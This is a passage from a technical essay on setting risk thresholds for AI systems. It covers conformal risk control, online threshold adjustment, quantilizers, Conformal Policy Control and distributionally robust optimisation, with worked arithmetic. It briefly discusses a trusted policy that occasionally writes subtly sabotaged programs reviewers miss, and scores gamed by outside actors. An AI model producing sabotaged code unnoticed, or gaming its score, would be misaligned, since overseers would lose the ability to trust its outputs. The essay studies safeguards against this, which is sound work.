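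Dividing by s makes the allowance for the unseen case much larger. The table gives the minimum number of cases an operator needs to certify anything, assuming none of them has any loss (own arithmetic).

| Tolerance, as a share of B | Average loss, on average | Average loss, 95% confidence | CVaR of the worst 5%, Yeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 399 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 1,999 |
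| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 19,999 |

With 60 clean cases, the lowest CVaR an operator can certify for the worst 5% is about a third of B. Yeh and colleagues describe their bound as certain, in contrast to high-probability bounds, but it treats both the calibration sample and the loss on the next case as random. An unlucky calibration sample can therefore lead to a threshold whose CVaR is above α.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that trades electricity. A model predicts the next day's hourly prices, and a program uses the predictions to decide when to charge and discharge. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, scales every trade. The data covered 2,189 days from 2011 to 2016, and each of ten random splits used about 610 of them for calibration. With a tolerance of 5 on the CVaR of the daily trading loss, the average loss was 3.9 on the worst 10% of test days, 4.0 on the worst 5% and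 3.3 on the worst 1%.

They set the loss limit B at 100λ, so smaller trades had a smaller worst loss. For the worst 1% of days, the allowance for the unseen day is still B divided by about six. At a tolerance of 2, this alone keeps the trades below about an eighth of full size, even if no calibration day had a loss (own arithmetic). They took the figure of 100 from the training and validation data, in which no loss exceeded it. A price spike larger than any in those data could break the guarantee. An earlier study of the same market had excluded days with prices above $500 per megawatt-hour as outliers.

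Yeh and colleagues reduce the performance lost to caution by building the calibration rule into the model's training. They split each training batch in half, calibrate the setting on one half, and adjust the model to perform better at that setting on the other. After training, they use fresh calibration data to determine the final setting. In the battery task, this improved the average objective, which is mainly profit, by 7% to 23%.

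They also used it to find polyps in colonoscopy images, with 400 images for calibration and a limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. At a tolerance of 1%, the original model wrongly marked 84% of healthy pixels, compared with 47% after the new training. At 10%, the figures were 26% and 15%. An operator who can retrain the model may therefore recover some of the loss from a cautious threshold without relaxing the tolerance.

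### Adjusting the threshold during use

Calibration in advance fails if later cases differ from the calibration cases, for instance because users change their questions. *Conformal Decision Theory*, by Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, instead has the operator adjust the setting after every case. Let λ run from 0, where the system takes a safe default action with no loss, to 1, where it acts most boldly. After each case, the operator changes it to

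λ − γ × (loss − α),

where γ controls the size of the steps. A loss above α tightens the setting, and a loss below α relaxes it. With losses of 0 or 1, a tolerance of 5% and a γ of 0.05, each failure lowers λ by 0.0475 and each success raises it by 0.0025. It therefore takes nineteen successes to undo one failure.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T cases, the total loss equals αT plus the net fall in λ divided by γ. Once λ drops below 0, the system takes only the safe action until λ recovers, which limits the net fall. If λ starts at 0.5, the number of failures can exceed 5% of the cases by at most 10.95 (own arithmetic). This holds for any sequence of cases, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing the current setting.

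The 5% limit therefore applies only in the long run. Up to 60 of the first 1,000 cases can fail (6%), as can up to 15 of the first 100 and all of the first 11. Larger steps reduce the number of early failures. With a γ of 0.5, at most the first two cases can fail before the system stops acting, but each failure then nearly halts it. The operator also has to learn the true loss after every case, so a budget of 60 expert labels covers only the first 60 cases, up to 13 of which can fail (own arithmetic).

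*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to CVaR. After every case, the operator updates both λ and the t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which Yeh and colleagues also use. The update for λ replaces the loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/s. A standard algorithm for online optimisation keeps t close to the value that would have been best in hindsight. For any sequence of bounded losses, the CVaR over the first T cases exceeds α by at most a constant divided by √T. For the average loss, this bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

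Chen and colleagues tested the rule with a tolerance of 0.1 for the worst 15% of cases, a γ of 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1. When λ starts at 0.5, their theorems give a limit above 1 for roughly the first 500 cases, which is uninformative because losses cannot exceed 1. The limit takes about 25,000 cases to fall to 0.2, which is still twice the tolerance (own arithmetic).

In practice, the rule did much better than these limits. The first test again involved filtering toxic responses, but they came from Llama 3.2-3B and were scored by classifiers instead of human raters. The mix of responses stayed the same in one stream of cases, gradually became more toxic in another, and varied sharply in toxicity in a third. The CVaR stayed close to the tolerance in all three. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used their 2025 method to fix a threshold from the first 1,000 samples. That threshold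 kept the CVaR far below the tolerance, so the system withheld many more responses than necessary.

In the second test, λ was the share of a portfolio in American stocks rather than government bonds, and the tolerance was an average loss of 1% on the worst 15% of days. From 1991 to 2025, the average loss on the worst days, measured over rolling 180-day periods, stayed near the tolerance. It rose modestly during crises such as 2008, because the rule reduces the share in stocks only after losses have occurred. The reported results of both tests exclude the first 100 cases, when the guarantee is weakest.

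A long-run guarantee lets later successes make up for early failures. That is reasonable when losses can be repaid or undone, as with a refunded order or a trading loss that later profits cover. But being more cautious later doesn't help a patient already harmed by a wrong answer. If one failure is bad enough to end the deployment, there will also be no later successes to make up for it.

For losses that cannot be undone, the operator should set the threshold in advance with a high-confidence guarantee. The online rule can still be useful with that threshold as a ceiling on λ. The system then becomes more cautious when losses mount and relaxes later, but never beyond the threshold. The ceiling doesn't weaken the long-run guarantee, because it only lowers λ (own derivation).

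## Limiting how far the system may move from a trusted policy

The thresholds in the previous section work because a stricter threshold withholds more outputs, which can't increase the loss. A system that always returns an output doesn't have this protection, because selecting harder replaces one output with another that may be worse. The operator can still limit the risk by capping how much more likely any output becomes than it was under a policy with a known record.

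### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer makes each output in the top-scoring share q exactly 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the others. Let the cost of an output be any number that is zero or more. The expected cost under the quantilizer is the average, over the base policy, of the cost times the likelihood ratio. Since the ratio never exceeds 1/q and the cost is never negative,

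expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy.

Drawing from the top 10% can therefore raise the expected cost at most tenfold, and drawing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. Taylor proved this in the paper that MIRI announced. The operator doesn't need to know the cost function or the shape of its tail. The same bound holds for a power-law cost as for a cost between 0 and 1, provided its average under the base policy is finite. A limit on the KL divergence gives no such guarantee.

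In the glitch example, the bound is exact because the glitched outputs all score at the top, which is the worst case. The score overstates the true value by 0.1 on average under the base policy, and so by at most 0.1/q on average under the quantilizer. For the top 1%, 0.1/q is 10, and subtracting it from the mean proxy score of 12.43 gives a guaranteed mean true value of 2.43, which is also the actual mean. An operator who knew only the average overstatement could therefore find the best share from unlabelled scores (own arithmetic).

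However, the operator has to know that average, and no sample can bound it without a limit on the worst error. If the operator knows that errors never exceed 100 points, 60 clean labels bound the average at 4.9 points. The guaranteed true value is then negative for every share. The operator would need about 600 clean labels before any share had a guaranteed value above zero (own arithmetic).

### In what sense the quantilizer is optimal

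Among all rules that keep the expected cost within 1/q times the base policy's for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest average score. If a rule makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, and only that output has a cost, the expected cost is more than 1/q times the base policy's. A rule that satisfies the bound for every cost function therefore can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer gets the highest average score under this cap because it raises the best-scoring outputs to the cap, in order of score, until no probability is left.

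*Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) derives the rule from uncertainty about the true value. The operator knows only that the score overstates the true value by at most k on average under the base policy, and an adversary chooses the true values within that limit. The adversary does the most damage by placing the overstatement on the outputs whose probability has risen most. The operator's best response is a quantilizer for some q, which guarantees an average true value of at least its mean score minus k/q. If this guarantee is below zero even for the best q, the system should do nothing.

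This guarantee requires randomness. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), a forum post, considers an agent that maximises the score plus a bonus for resembling human demonstrations. This agent tends to settle on a single action, which may do unlimited hidden harm.

An operator who knows something about which outputs are bad can do better than a quantilizer. In the glitch example, discarding every output that scores above 10 would remove all the glitches. The top 0.1% of the remaining outputs would then have a mean true value of 3.37 instead of zero.

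### From sixty labels to a setting

If none of 60 labelled outputs from the base policy fails, its failure rate is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence. Dividing this bound by the tolerance gives q, the smallest share that the operator can justify. This is about 0.24 for a tolerance of 20% and about 0.97, or almost no selection, for a tolerance of 5%. If one of the 60 outputs fails, q rises to 0.38 for a 20% tolerance (own arithmetic).

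For best-of-N, the worst case is that every failure outscores every good output. The system then returns a failure whenever at least one of the N candidates is a failure. If the base policy's failure rate is p, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

After n clean labels, the upper bound on p satisfies (1 − p)^n = δ, so the failure rate of best-of-N is at most 1 − δ^(N/n). With 60 clean labels and 95% confidence, this bound is 18.1% for N = 4 and 22.1% for N = 5. A 20% tolerance therefore allows four candidates, and a 5% tolerance allows only one. The table gives the number of clean labels needed at 95% confidence (own arithmetic).

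| Tolerance | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | 215 | 860 |
| 5% | 234 | 935 | 3,738 |
| 1% | 1,193 | 4,770 | 19,077 |

The number of labels needed from the base policy grows in proportion to N. Labelling only selected outputs takes far fewer labels, but they certify only one setting. Labels from the base policy cover every q and N, because the only unknown is the base policy's failure rate. The operator can therefore choose a setting after seeing the labels without suffering from the winner's curse.

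### Where the trusted policy comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The picker is very likely safe without inspecting any apples. But someone has to know that the heap is mostly sound, and the paper raises the question of where such trusted distributions come from.

Prinster and colleagues say the trusted policy can be any policy whose risk the operator already accepts, such as a previous deployment or an industry default. The guarantee is only as strong as the evidence about that policy. Labels can provide this evidence for failures that experts recognise, but reviewers may miss others. If the trusted policy writes a subtly sabotaged program once in 10,000 attempts and no reviewer notices, as many as one in 100 of the top-scoring 1% of programs could be sabotaged.

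The bound also assumes that an output is as harmful after selection begins as it was before. *Embedded Agency* warns that people who want to manipulate a system have reason to wait until testing is over. Suppose sellers learn that a shopping assistant picks the offer with the highest score, and start writing their offers to score well. The assistant's options then come from a different distribution, which the old labels don't cover.

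### Many small steps

According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes ten decisions in a row and draws each from the top half of its options, a harm that requires a particular sequence of ten can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the trusted policy, even though each decision looks cautious.

This doesn't matter if each decision has its own separate cost and doesn't affect the others, because the total expected cost then at most doubles. When the costs depend on combinations of decisions, the operator can apply the quantilizer to whole sequences instead. To keep the ratio for a sequence of ten decisions at 100, a system that quantilizes each step must draw from the top 63% every time. If each step contributes an independent, standard normal score, the total score then averages 6.0. Drawing from the top 1% of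 whole sequences keeps the ratio within the same cap but raises the average total to 8.4 (own arithmetic).

Quantilizing whole sequences is feasible for a language model, which can write a hundred complete answers and pick from the best. An agent that acts in the world needs a model that predicts each plan's consequences, because it can't carry out a hundred complete plans to see which scores best. Errors in that model become part of the error in the score.

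### When imitation or full optimisation is better

Carey's post is about the hidden effects of an action, meaning those the score doesn't measure. If these effects can only be harmful, and the demonstrations contain limited harm on average, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If they can only be beneficial, full optimisation may be best, although imitation can have the better guarantee if the demonstrations bring large hidden benefits.

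If hidden effects can be very good or very bad, only imitation has a guarantee. Suppose that half of a human adviser's recommendations bring a hidden gain of 100 and the other half a hidden loss of 100, so following the adviser is harmless on average. If the highest-scoring tenth of recommendations are all harmful, the quantilizer loses 100 every time. The 1/q bound still holds for the losses alone, which average 50 under the adviser, but an operator who knew only the adviser's net record could not foresee the danger. The labels used to set q should therefore record harm separately from benefit, so that the two don't cancel out.

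Carey thinks fully general, autonomous tasks involve hidden effects of both kinds, because ordinary actions have complex consequences far into the future. The quantilizer's assumption is more plausible for narrower tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough. Even there, quantilizing is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions score substantially better than average, because otherwise moving away from the base policy adds risk for little gain.

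### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that limiting optimisation reduces performance too much. The settings above support this concern. If the score is accurate and the true value is standard normal, a q of 0.24 gives a mean true value of about 1.29, less than half the 2.67 available from the top 1% (own arithmetic). *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

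Part of this loss comes from assuming that every failure gets a top score. A useful score usually ranks many failures low, so selection removes them. An operator who knows which outputs failed, and how likely the new policy is to produce them, can often justify optimising harder. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem how a quantilizing agent could adapt its threshold as it gains experience, instead of having a person supply it.

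### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues use labelled data to set the limit in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a safe policy, whose average loss the operator already accepts, and an optimised policy, which developers can train in any way. For each output, they take the smaller of two values: the optimised policy's probability, and the safe policy's probability multiplied by a number β. They then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

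The table shows how this works when there are only three possible outputs (own arithmetic).

| Policy | Adequate output | Good output | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Clipped at β = 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Clipped at β = 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| Optimised policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |

As β increases, the system moves from almost the safe policy to almost the optimised policy. At β = 5, it produces good outputs more than twice as often as the optimised policy does, because clipping mostly removes harmful outputs.

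After rescaling, the likelihood ratios can exceed β. At β = 1, the clipped probabilities add up to only 0.2, so rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by five and makes the harmful output five times as likely as under the safe policy. To compare β with a quantilizer's 1/q, an operator first has to divide β by the sum of the clipped probabilities.

To choose β, the operator labels a set of outputs from the safe policy. For each β, every labelled output gets a weight w, its probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the safe one. As in standard conformal risk control, the operator adds an unseen case with the worst possible loss, B. This case gets the largest weight that any output could have, w_max. The setting passes if

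(sum of w × loss + w_max × B) / (sum of w + w_max) ≤ α.

The operator starts with the smallest β and raises it until a value fails, then uses the last value that passed. The operator stops at the first failure because a larger β could pass by luck.

If all n labels are clean and their weights average 1, as they do in expectation, the largest ratio that passes is nα/(1 − α) when B is 1. With 60 labels, this is 3.2 for a tolerance of 5% and 15 for a tolerance of 20%. The quantilizer calculation above allowed only 1.03 and 4.1, mainly because it holds with 95% confidence, whereas this one holds only on average over calibration samples (own arithmetic). When the clipped policy mostly produces outputs that are missing from the labelled sample, the labels' total weight is very small, so the unseen case dominates the average and the search stops.

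To deploy the clipped policy, the system uses *rejection sampling*. It draws outputs from the optimised policy until it accepts one. The probability of accepting an output is β times its probability under the safe policy divided by its probability under the optimised policy, capped at 1. At β = 1 in the example, the system accepts all adequate outputs, 30% of good ones and one in 60 harmful ones. Overall, it accepts one draw in five (own arithmetic). When β is small, drawing from the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance rule is usually more efficient.

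Rejection sampling needs only the two policies' probabilities for each drawn output, so it also works for texts and molecular sequences, which are too numerous to list. The operator can change the tolerance without retraining either model, but a stricter tolerance can require many more draws.

### What the guarantee depends on

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

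where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 10%, the guaranteed limit is 14.5%, almost three times the stated tolerance (own arithmetic). The operator doesn't know ε exactly. With 60 labels and a tolerance of 5%, replacing one clean output with a failure that has the largest weight would cut the permitted ratio from 3.2 to about 1.5. The chosen setting is stable only if such replacements are rare (own arithmetic).

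The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β, and clipping ensures this. If β rises by 10%, no output's probability rises by more than 10% or falls by more than about 9%. This holds for any pair of policies, so the operator doesn't have to assume anything about how losses vary in the environment.

The paper's experiments approximate the weights. After several rounds of improvement, the calibration data come from several policies, and the exact weights require summing over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the earlier data as independent draws from a mixture of those policies. They also estimate w_max as the largest weight in a sample of outputs. This estimate brings back the original difficulty, since a sample can miss a rare output with a very large weight.

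An operator who calibrates only on the initial safe policy can avoid this estimate. No weight can exceed β divided by the sum of the clipped probabilities before rescaling. In the example, the bound is 1/0.2 = 5. The sum is the share of draws from the optimised policy that the system would accept, so the operator can estimate it from unlabelled draws (own derivation). A very small share takes many draws to estimate.

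The remaining conditions are similar to those of standard conformal risk control. Losses must have a known limit, and the kinds of requests users make must stay the same. The guarantee holds on average over requests, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context.

### Losses that can rise as the threshold becomes stricter

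The same safe-to-aggressive search can set a threshold even when a stricter one may increase the loss. Suppose a medical answer contains three claims, in which the system is 90%, 80% and 70% confident, and only the first is false. With all three claims kept, one-third of the answer is false. Raising the confidence threshold to 75% removes the third claim and makes the answer half false, and raising it to 85% leaves only the false claim.

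For such losses, Prinster and colleagues propose *generalised conformal risk control*. The operator picks the least strict threshold such that it and every stricter threshold pass the standard test. They prove that the expected loss is then at most α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which any case's loss changes with the threshold, and ε is the average change in the chosen threshold when one calibration case replaces another.

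They also show that the search alone doesn't guarantee the tolerance. The table gives their counterexample, rescaled to a tolerance of 2 and a worst loss of 3.

| Case | Setting 1 (boldest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The operator calibrates on two of the cases and deploys the system on the remaining one. A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 3. If the operator leaves out the first case, all four settings pass, and the operator picks setting 1, where the first case loses 3. Leaving out the second case leads to setting 2, and leaving out the third leads to setting 3. The left-out case loses 3 every time, 50% above the tolerance.

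Several other methods handle these losses. The simplest replaces each case's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss can't rise as the threshold tightens, so standard conformal risk control applies, but the resulting threshold can be far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the standard proof has two steps. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and the second shows that a stable choice controls the risk. The second step therefore also applies to other stable algorithms, even if the loss can rise.

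An operator who can bound the effect of instability can subtract that bound from the tolerance before calibrating. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this approach with simultaneous control of the risk at every threshold on a grid. Simultaneous control needs no stability assumption but typically requires a larger safety margin.

### Tests on medical answers, data selection and sequence design

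Prinster and colleagues tested the generalised threshold rule on a set of about 4,850 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The loss was the share of retained claims that were false. The team calibrated the rule on 70% of the questions, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

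The average false share stayed at or below the target for all 20 tolerances, from 0.5% to 10%. The rule kept at least as many true claims as either alternative, and often many more. One alternative used the highest loss at any stricter threshold, and the other was the high-confidence method Learn then Test.

This is good evidence that the rule works with about 3,400 calibration questions, but the theorem explains little of the result. The share of false claims in an answer jumps whenever a claim drops out, so no finite K exists for a continuous threshold. On the experiment's grid of 200 thresholds, K is finite but can be so large that the guarantee is of little use (own derivation). A language model also produced the labels, so the experiment controlled the rate of claims that this model judged false.

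The second experiment used much smaller calibration sets. A program chose which records to label next to improve a prediction model. It was more likely to choose records with uncertain predictions, which were also more likely to be infeasible. The three datasets described a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, with 1,503 to 33,005 records each. Prinster and colleagues created the feasibility rule themselves because the datasets didn't have one.

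The program started with 48 labelled records, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. Conformal Policy Control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the limit. With ten clean calibration cases, the rule allows a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5, so the program had to stay close to its starting distribution (own arithmetic).

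The sequence-design task used an artificial function that imitates some of the difficulties of protein design. Each sequence had 32 positions with 32 possible symbols at each, and some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. A small language model proposed sequences, and further training on the scored results improved it over 20 rounds. Without a limit, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon became infeasible. The limit controlled this rate, and with tolerances above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without a limit.

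A supplementary experiment tested Conformal Policy Control on an existing optimiser that learns to avoid infeasible points. On its own, the optimiser had a violation rate above the 40% target at all three levels of randomness tested, and users could not tell from its settings how to reach that target. With Conformal Policy Control added, the rate stayed well below 40%, and the solutions were about as good or better.

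These results weaken the objection that limiting optimisation always reduces performance. However, an infeasible sequence in these tests only wasted an evaluation, so a program could benefit from a tolerance above 60%. Where failures cause harm, an operator would need a far lower tolerance, and the experiments don't show how much performance would remain.

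## Guarding against the worst plausible distribution

A quantilizer's cap on the likelihood ratio works for every cost function, which is partly why the settings it justifies are so cautious. An operator who can rule out some distributions of the error can often optimise harder. The general method, *distributionally robust optimisation*, is to define a set of distributions compatible with what is known, find the worst result of each setting over that set, and pick the setting whose worst result is best.

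The guarantee holds if the true distribution is in the set. A larger set protects against more distributions but leads to a more cautious setting, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the set.

### When only the mean and variance are known

An early example is the economist Herbert Scarf's 1958 rule for ordering stock. A shop buys units at a cost c, sells them at a price r, and throws away whatever is left. It knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, but nothing else about the distribution. If a is c/r, Scarf's rule is to order

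μ + (σ/2) × [√((1 − a)/a) − √(a/(1 − a))].

The shop orders nothing if a(1 + σ²/μ²) is above 1, because any order could then lose money on average.

Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the shop buys at 2 and sells at 10. Scarf's rule gives an order of 122.5. In the worst case, demand is 85 four times out of five and 160 otherwise, and the average profit is 680. If demand is actually normal, the best order is 125.2, but Scarf's order earns only 0.05% less (own arithmetic). The loss is small because profit changes gradually with the size of the order.

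Limiting how often a rare event happens is much more expensive. For an error with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *Cantelli's inequality* is

P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

To keep the chance of exceeding a limit to at most α, the operator therefore needs the mean to be √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations below the limit. The table compares this margin with the one for a normal distribution (own calculations).

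| Acceptable exceedance rate | Cantelli margin | Normal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 |

No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter, because the errors in the glitch example reach this one. They have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so a margin of 31.6 standard deviations above the mean ends at exactly 100, and one output in 1,000 does have an error of 100. For a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the 99.9th percentile would be about 9.9 (own arithmetic).

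However, the operator has to know the variance, which is hard to estimate from a small sample when the tail is heavy. In the glitch example, 94% of samples of 60 have a standard deviation of zero, so the margin is also zero. With the earlier power-law error, where P(X > x) = 1/x³, the largest 1/60 of errors account for 68% of the variance, yet more than a third of samples of 60 contain none of them (own arithmetic). The sample variance is finite even when the true variance is infinite, so in that case the operator gets a meaningless margin.

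With about 60 labels, Wilks's rule bounds the frequency of large errors better than Cantelli's inequality, because it doesn't require knowing the variance. If the errors are normal, the largest of 59 averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, about half the margin Cantelli's inequality needs for the same 5% bound.

### Cantelli's inequality as a training constraint

Cantelli's inequality is more useful when a simulator can supply plenty of data. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use it to train agents that must keep their total cost below a limit in at least 98% of episodes. Their method, Canary, tries to keep the limit at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost.

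An agent could instead learn from a direct estimate of the violation rate, but only the few episodes that break the limit contribute to it. As the tolerance shrinks, the estimate becomes noisier relative to the violation rate, and the same happens with CVaR. Tangri and Calliess find that the relative noise in estimates of the mean and variance stays stable as long as costs are common, because every episode with a cost contributes to them. Their analysis also assumes that the fourth moment of the cost is not too large relative to the square of the second, an assumption that can fail when the tail is heavy.

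The Canary experiments used three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent moves towards a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and receives a penalty for each visit to an icy tile. The table compares Canary with the strongest CVaR method and an agent with no constraint, using averages over 30 training runs. A run counts as safe if its violation rate is at most 2% over the second half of training.

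| Environment and method | Violation rate | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt: Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt: CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt: no constraint | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal: Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal: CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal: no constraint | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake: Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake: CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
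| IcyLake: no constraint | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate everywhere, but eight of its 90 runs still broke the 2% limit. The theoretical bound on violations during training doesn't account for errors in estimating the mean and variance. In PointGoal, the CVaR method was safe just as often and earned a higher average reward, though the difference in reward is within the noise.

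A normal model would have badly underestimated the violation rates. The cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, so a normal distribution predicts violation rates of around one in a billion and one in ten million. Tangri and Calliess report that the actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher. Cantelli's inequality gives upper bounds of 2.6% and 3.8% at those distances, which overstate the actual rates by factors of about 13 and 3.5 (own arithmetic). Both distances are less than seven standard deviations, so the agents in these two environments had not fully met Canary's own constraint, and most runs were safe only because the inequality is so conservative.

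### Sets around the observed data

An operator can also define the set as every distribution within some distance of the observed sample. The distance measure determines which departures from the sample the set includes.

A *chi-squared* set contains every reweighting of the sample for which the average of (nw − 1)² is at most a chosen radius s, where w is a case's new weight and 1/n its original weight. The worst mean loss over this set is the sample mean plus √s sample standard deviations, provided this requires no negative weights (own derivation). But reweighting can't add a kind of error the sample lacks. If 60 labelled cases contain no glitches, neither does any distribution in the set, whatever the radius.

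The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein set does include distributions with errors larger than any in the sample. Turning 60 error-free labels into the glitch distribution means moving one output in 1,000 by 100 points, so the distance is 0.1. This distance equals the mean error, so the earlier impossibility result applies: without a limit on the worst error, no sample can establish that a given radius is large enough (own derivation).

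The radius therefore becomes another setting the operator must choose. At zero, the operator trusts the sample completely, and as the radius grows, the system optimises less. The standard advice is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, argue that this is usually far too cautious, because a set of that size protects every possible decision at once when the operator needs only one safe setting. The required Wasserstein radius also shrinks very slowly as data is added if each case has many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data (own arithmetic).

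Their alternative is to split the data into two groups. The operator uses the first group to solve the robust problem at many radii, which gives one candidate setting per radius. They call these candidates the *solution path*. The operator then checks each candidate on the second group, keeps those that satisfy the constraint with a margin for sampling error, and chooses the best performer among them. One version of the margin covers all the candidates together, and a smaller one covers a single candidate. Lam and Qian prove that the smaller margin is enough in the limit of large samples, under additional conditions.

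They tested this on problems with ten decision variables and 200 data points. The aim was to minimise a linear objective while satisfying a random constraint 90% of the time. The table shows the average objective, where lower is better, and the percentage of 1,000 repetitions in which the chosen solution actually met the 90% requirement. The target for that percentage was 95%.

| Robust method | Standard set size | Held-out data, single-candidate margin | Held-out data, no margin |
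|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | −1.83 (100%) | −2.73 (100%) | −2.73 (100%) |
| Ellipsoid around the mean | −3.57 (100%) | −4.43 (97.5%) | −5.15 (76.9%) |
| Sampled constraints | −3.90 (99.7%) | −4.46 (85.1%) | −4.91 (44.7%) |

The standard sizes were much too conservative. For the mean-and-variance method, the best radius was zero, so the operator could treat the estimated mean and variance as exact. The Cantelli margin of three standard deviations was already more than enough for normal data. All these experiments used normal data, and none included a Wasserstein or chi-squared set, so they don't show how well the method would find a radius for heavy-tailed errors.

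The last column shows the winner's curse. Without a margin, the operator picks candidates that looked safe by luck. The 85.1% shows the risk of small samples. That experiment left only 50 cases for checking, and sometimes none of the candidates was safe.

With 60 labels, the margin has the same flaw as the textbook interval for rare failures: it shrinks to zero when a candidate shows no failures. If the operator uses 30 labels for checking and tolerates a 5% failure rate, a candidate whose true rate is slightly above 5% would show no failures, and so pass, 21% of the time (own arithmetic). The operator can keep the solution path but use Learn then Test for the check, starting with the largest radius. That takes at least 59 failure-free cases in the second group alone.

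### Optimising a lower estimate

Under *pessimism*, the system optimises a lower estimate of an output's value instead of the estimate itself. Suppose one draft scores 9 with a typical error of 4, and another scores 7 with a typical error of 1. Subtracting the typical error leaves 5 for the first draft and 6 for the second, so the system chooses the second. The worst value over a set of plausible distributions is also a lower estimate, so pessimism is closely related to distributionally robust optimisation.

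Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, built pessimism into the training of the score. Their method is for design problems, such as finding a protein or a robot body, where the designer has measurements of past designs but can't test new ones. During training, it repeatedly alters known designs to raise the model's prediction. The predictions for these altered designs are likely to be too high, so the training objective adds a penalty of α times the gap between their average prediction and the average for the known designs.

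The penalty weight α is hard to set. If it is too small, the model still overrates strange designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the existing data. To find the right value, the designer would have to measure new designs, which is what the method is meant to avoid. Under several assumptions, the theory guarantees that if α is "sufficiently large", the average prediction for designs found by the search is not too high, but the designer doesn't know how large that is.

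Trabucco and colleagues instead set a limit τ on the gap in predictions and let training adjust α to meet it. After rescaling the objective, they could use one value of τ for all four tasks with continuous designs and another for all three with discrete designs. This makes the choice easier, but an operator with a new task has to trust that the value works for it too.

They scored each method by the best of its 128 proposed designs, according to the true objective. Their method averaged 0.985 on a common scale, against 0.852 for the runner-up. On the median design, it led the next-best method by only 0.590 to 0.574. In three of the four continuous tasks, its median design was worse than the best one already in the data. An operator who can't test the proposals before using one should give more weight to the median.

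### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply pessimism when a language model answers a prompt, without retraining anything. Their algorithm approximates the policy that maximises

average score − β × D,

where D is half the chi-squared divergence (the average squared distance of the likelihood ratio from 1). The best policy multiplies each output's base probability by a weight,

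max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Outputs that score below λ drop out, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line. With a KL penalty it would rise exponentially.

*Inference-Time Pessimism* works in four steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the N weights average 1.
3. Draw outputs from the base policy again, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could have.
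4. Return the first accepted output. If none of N draws is accepted, return one more random draw.

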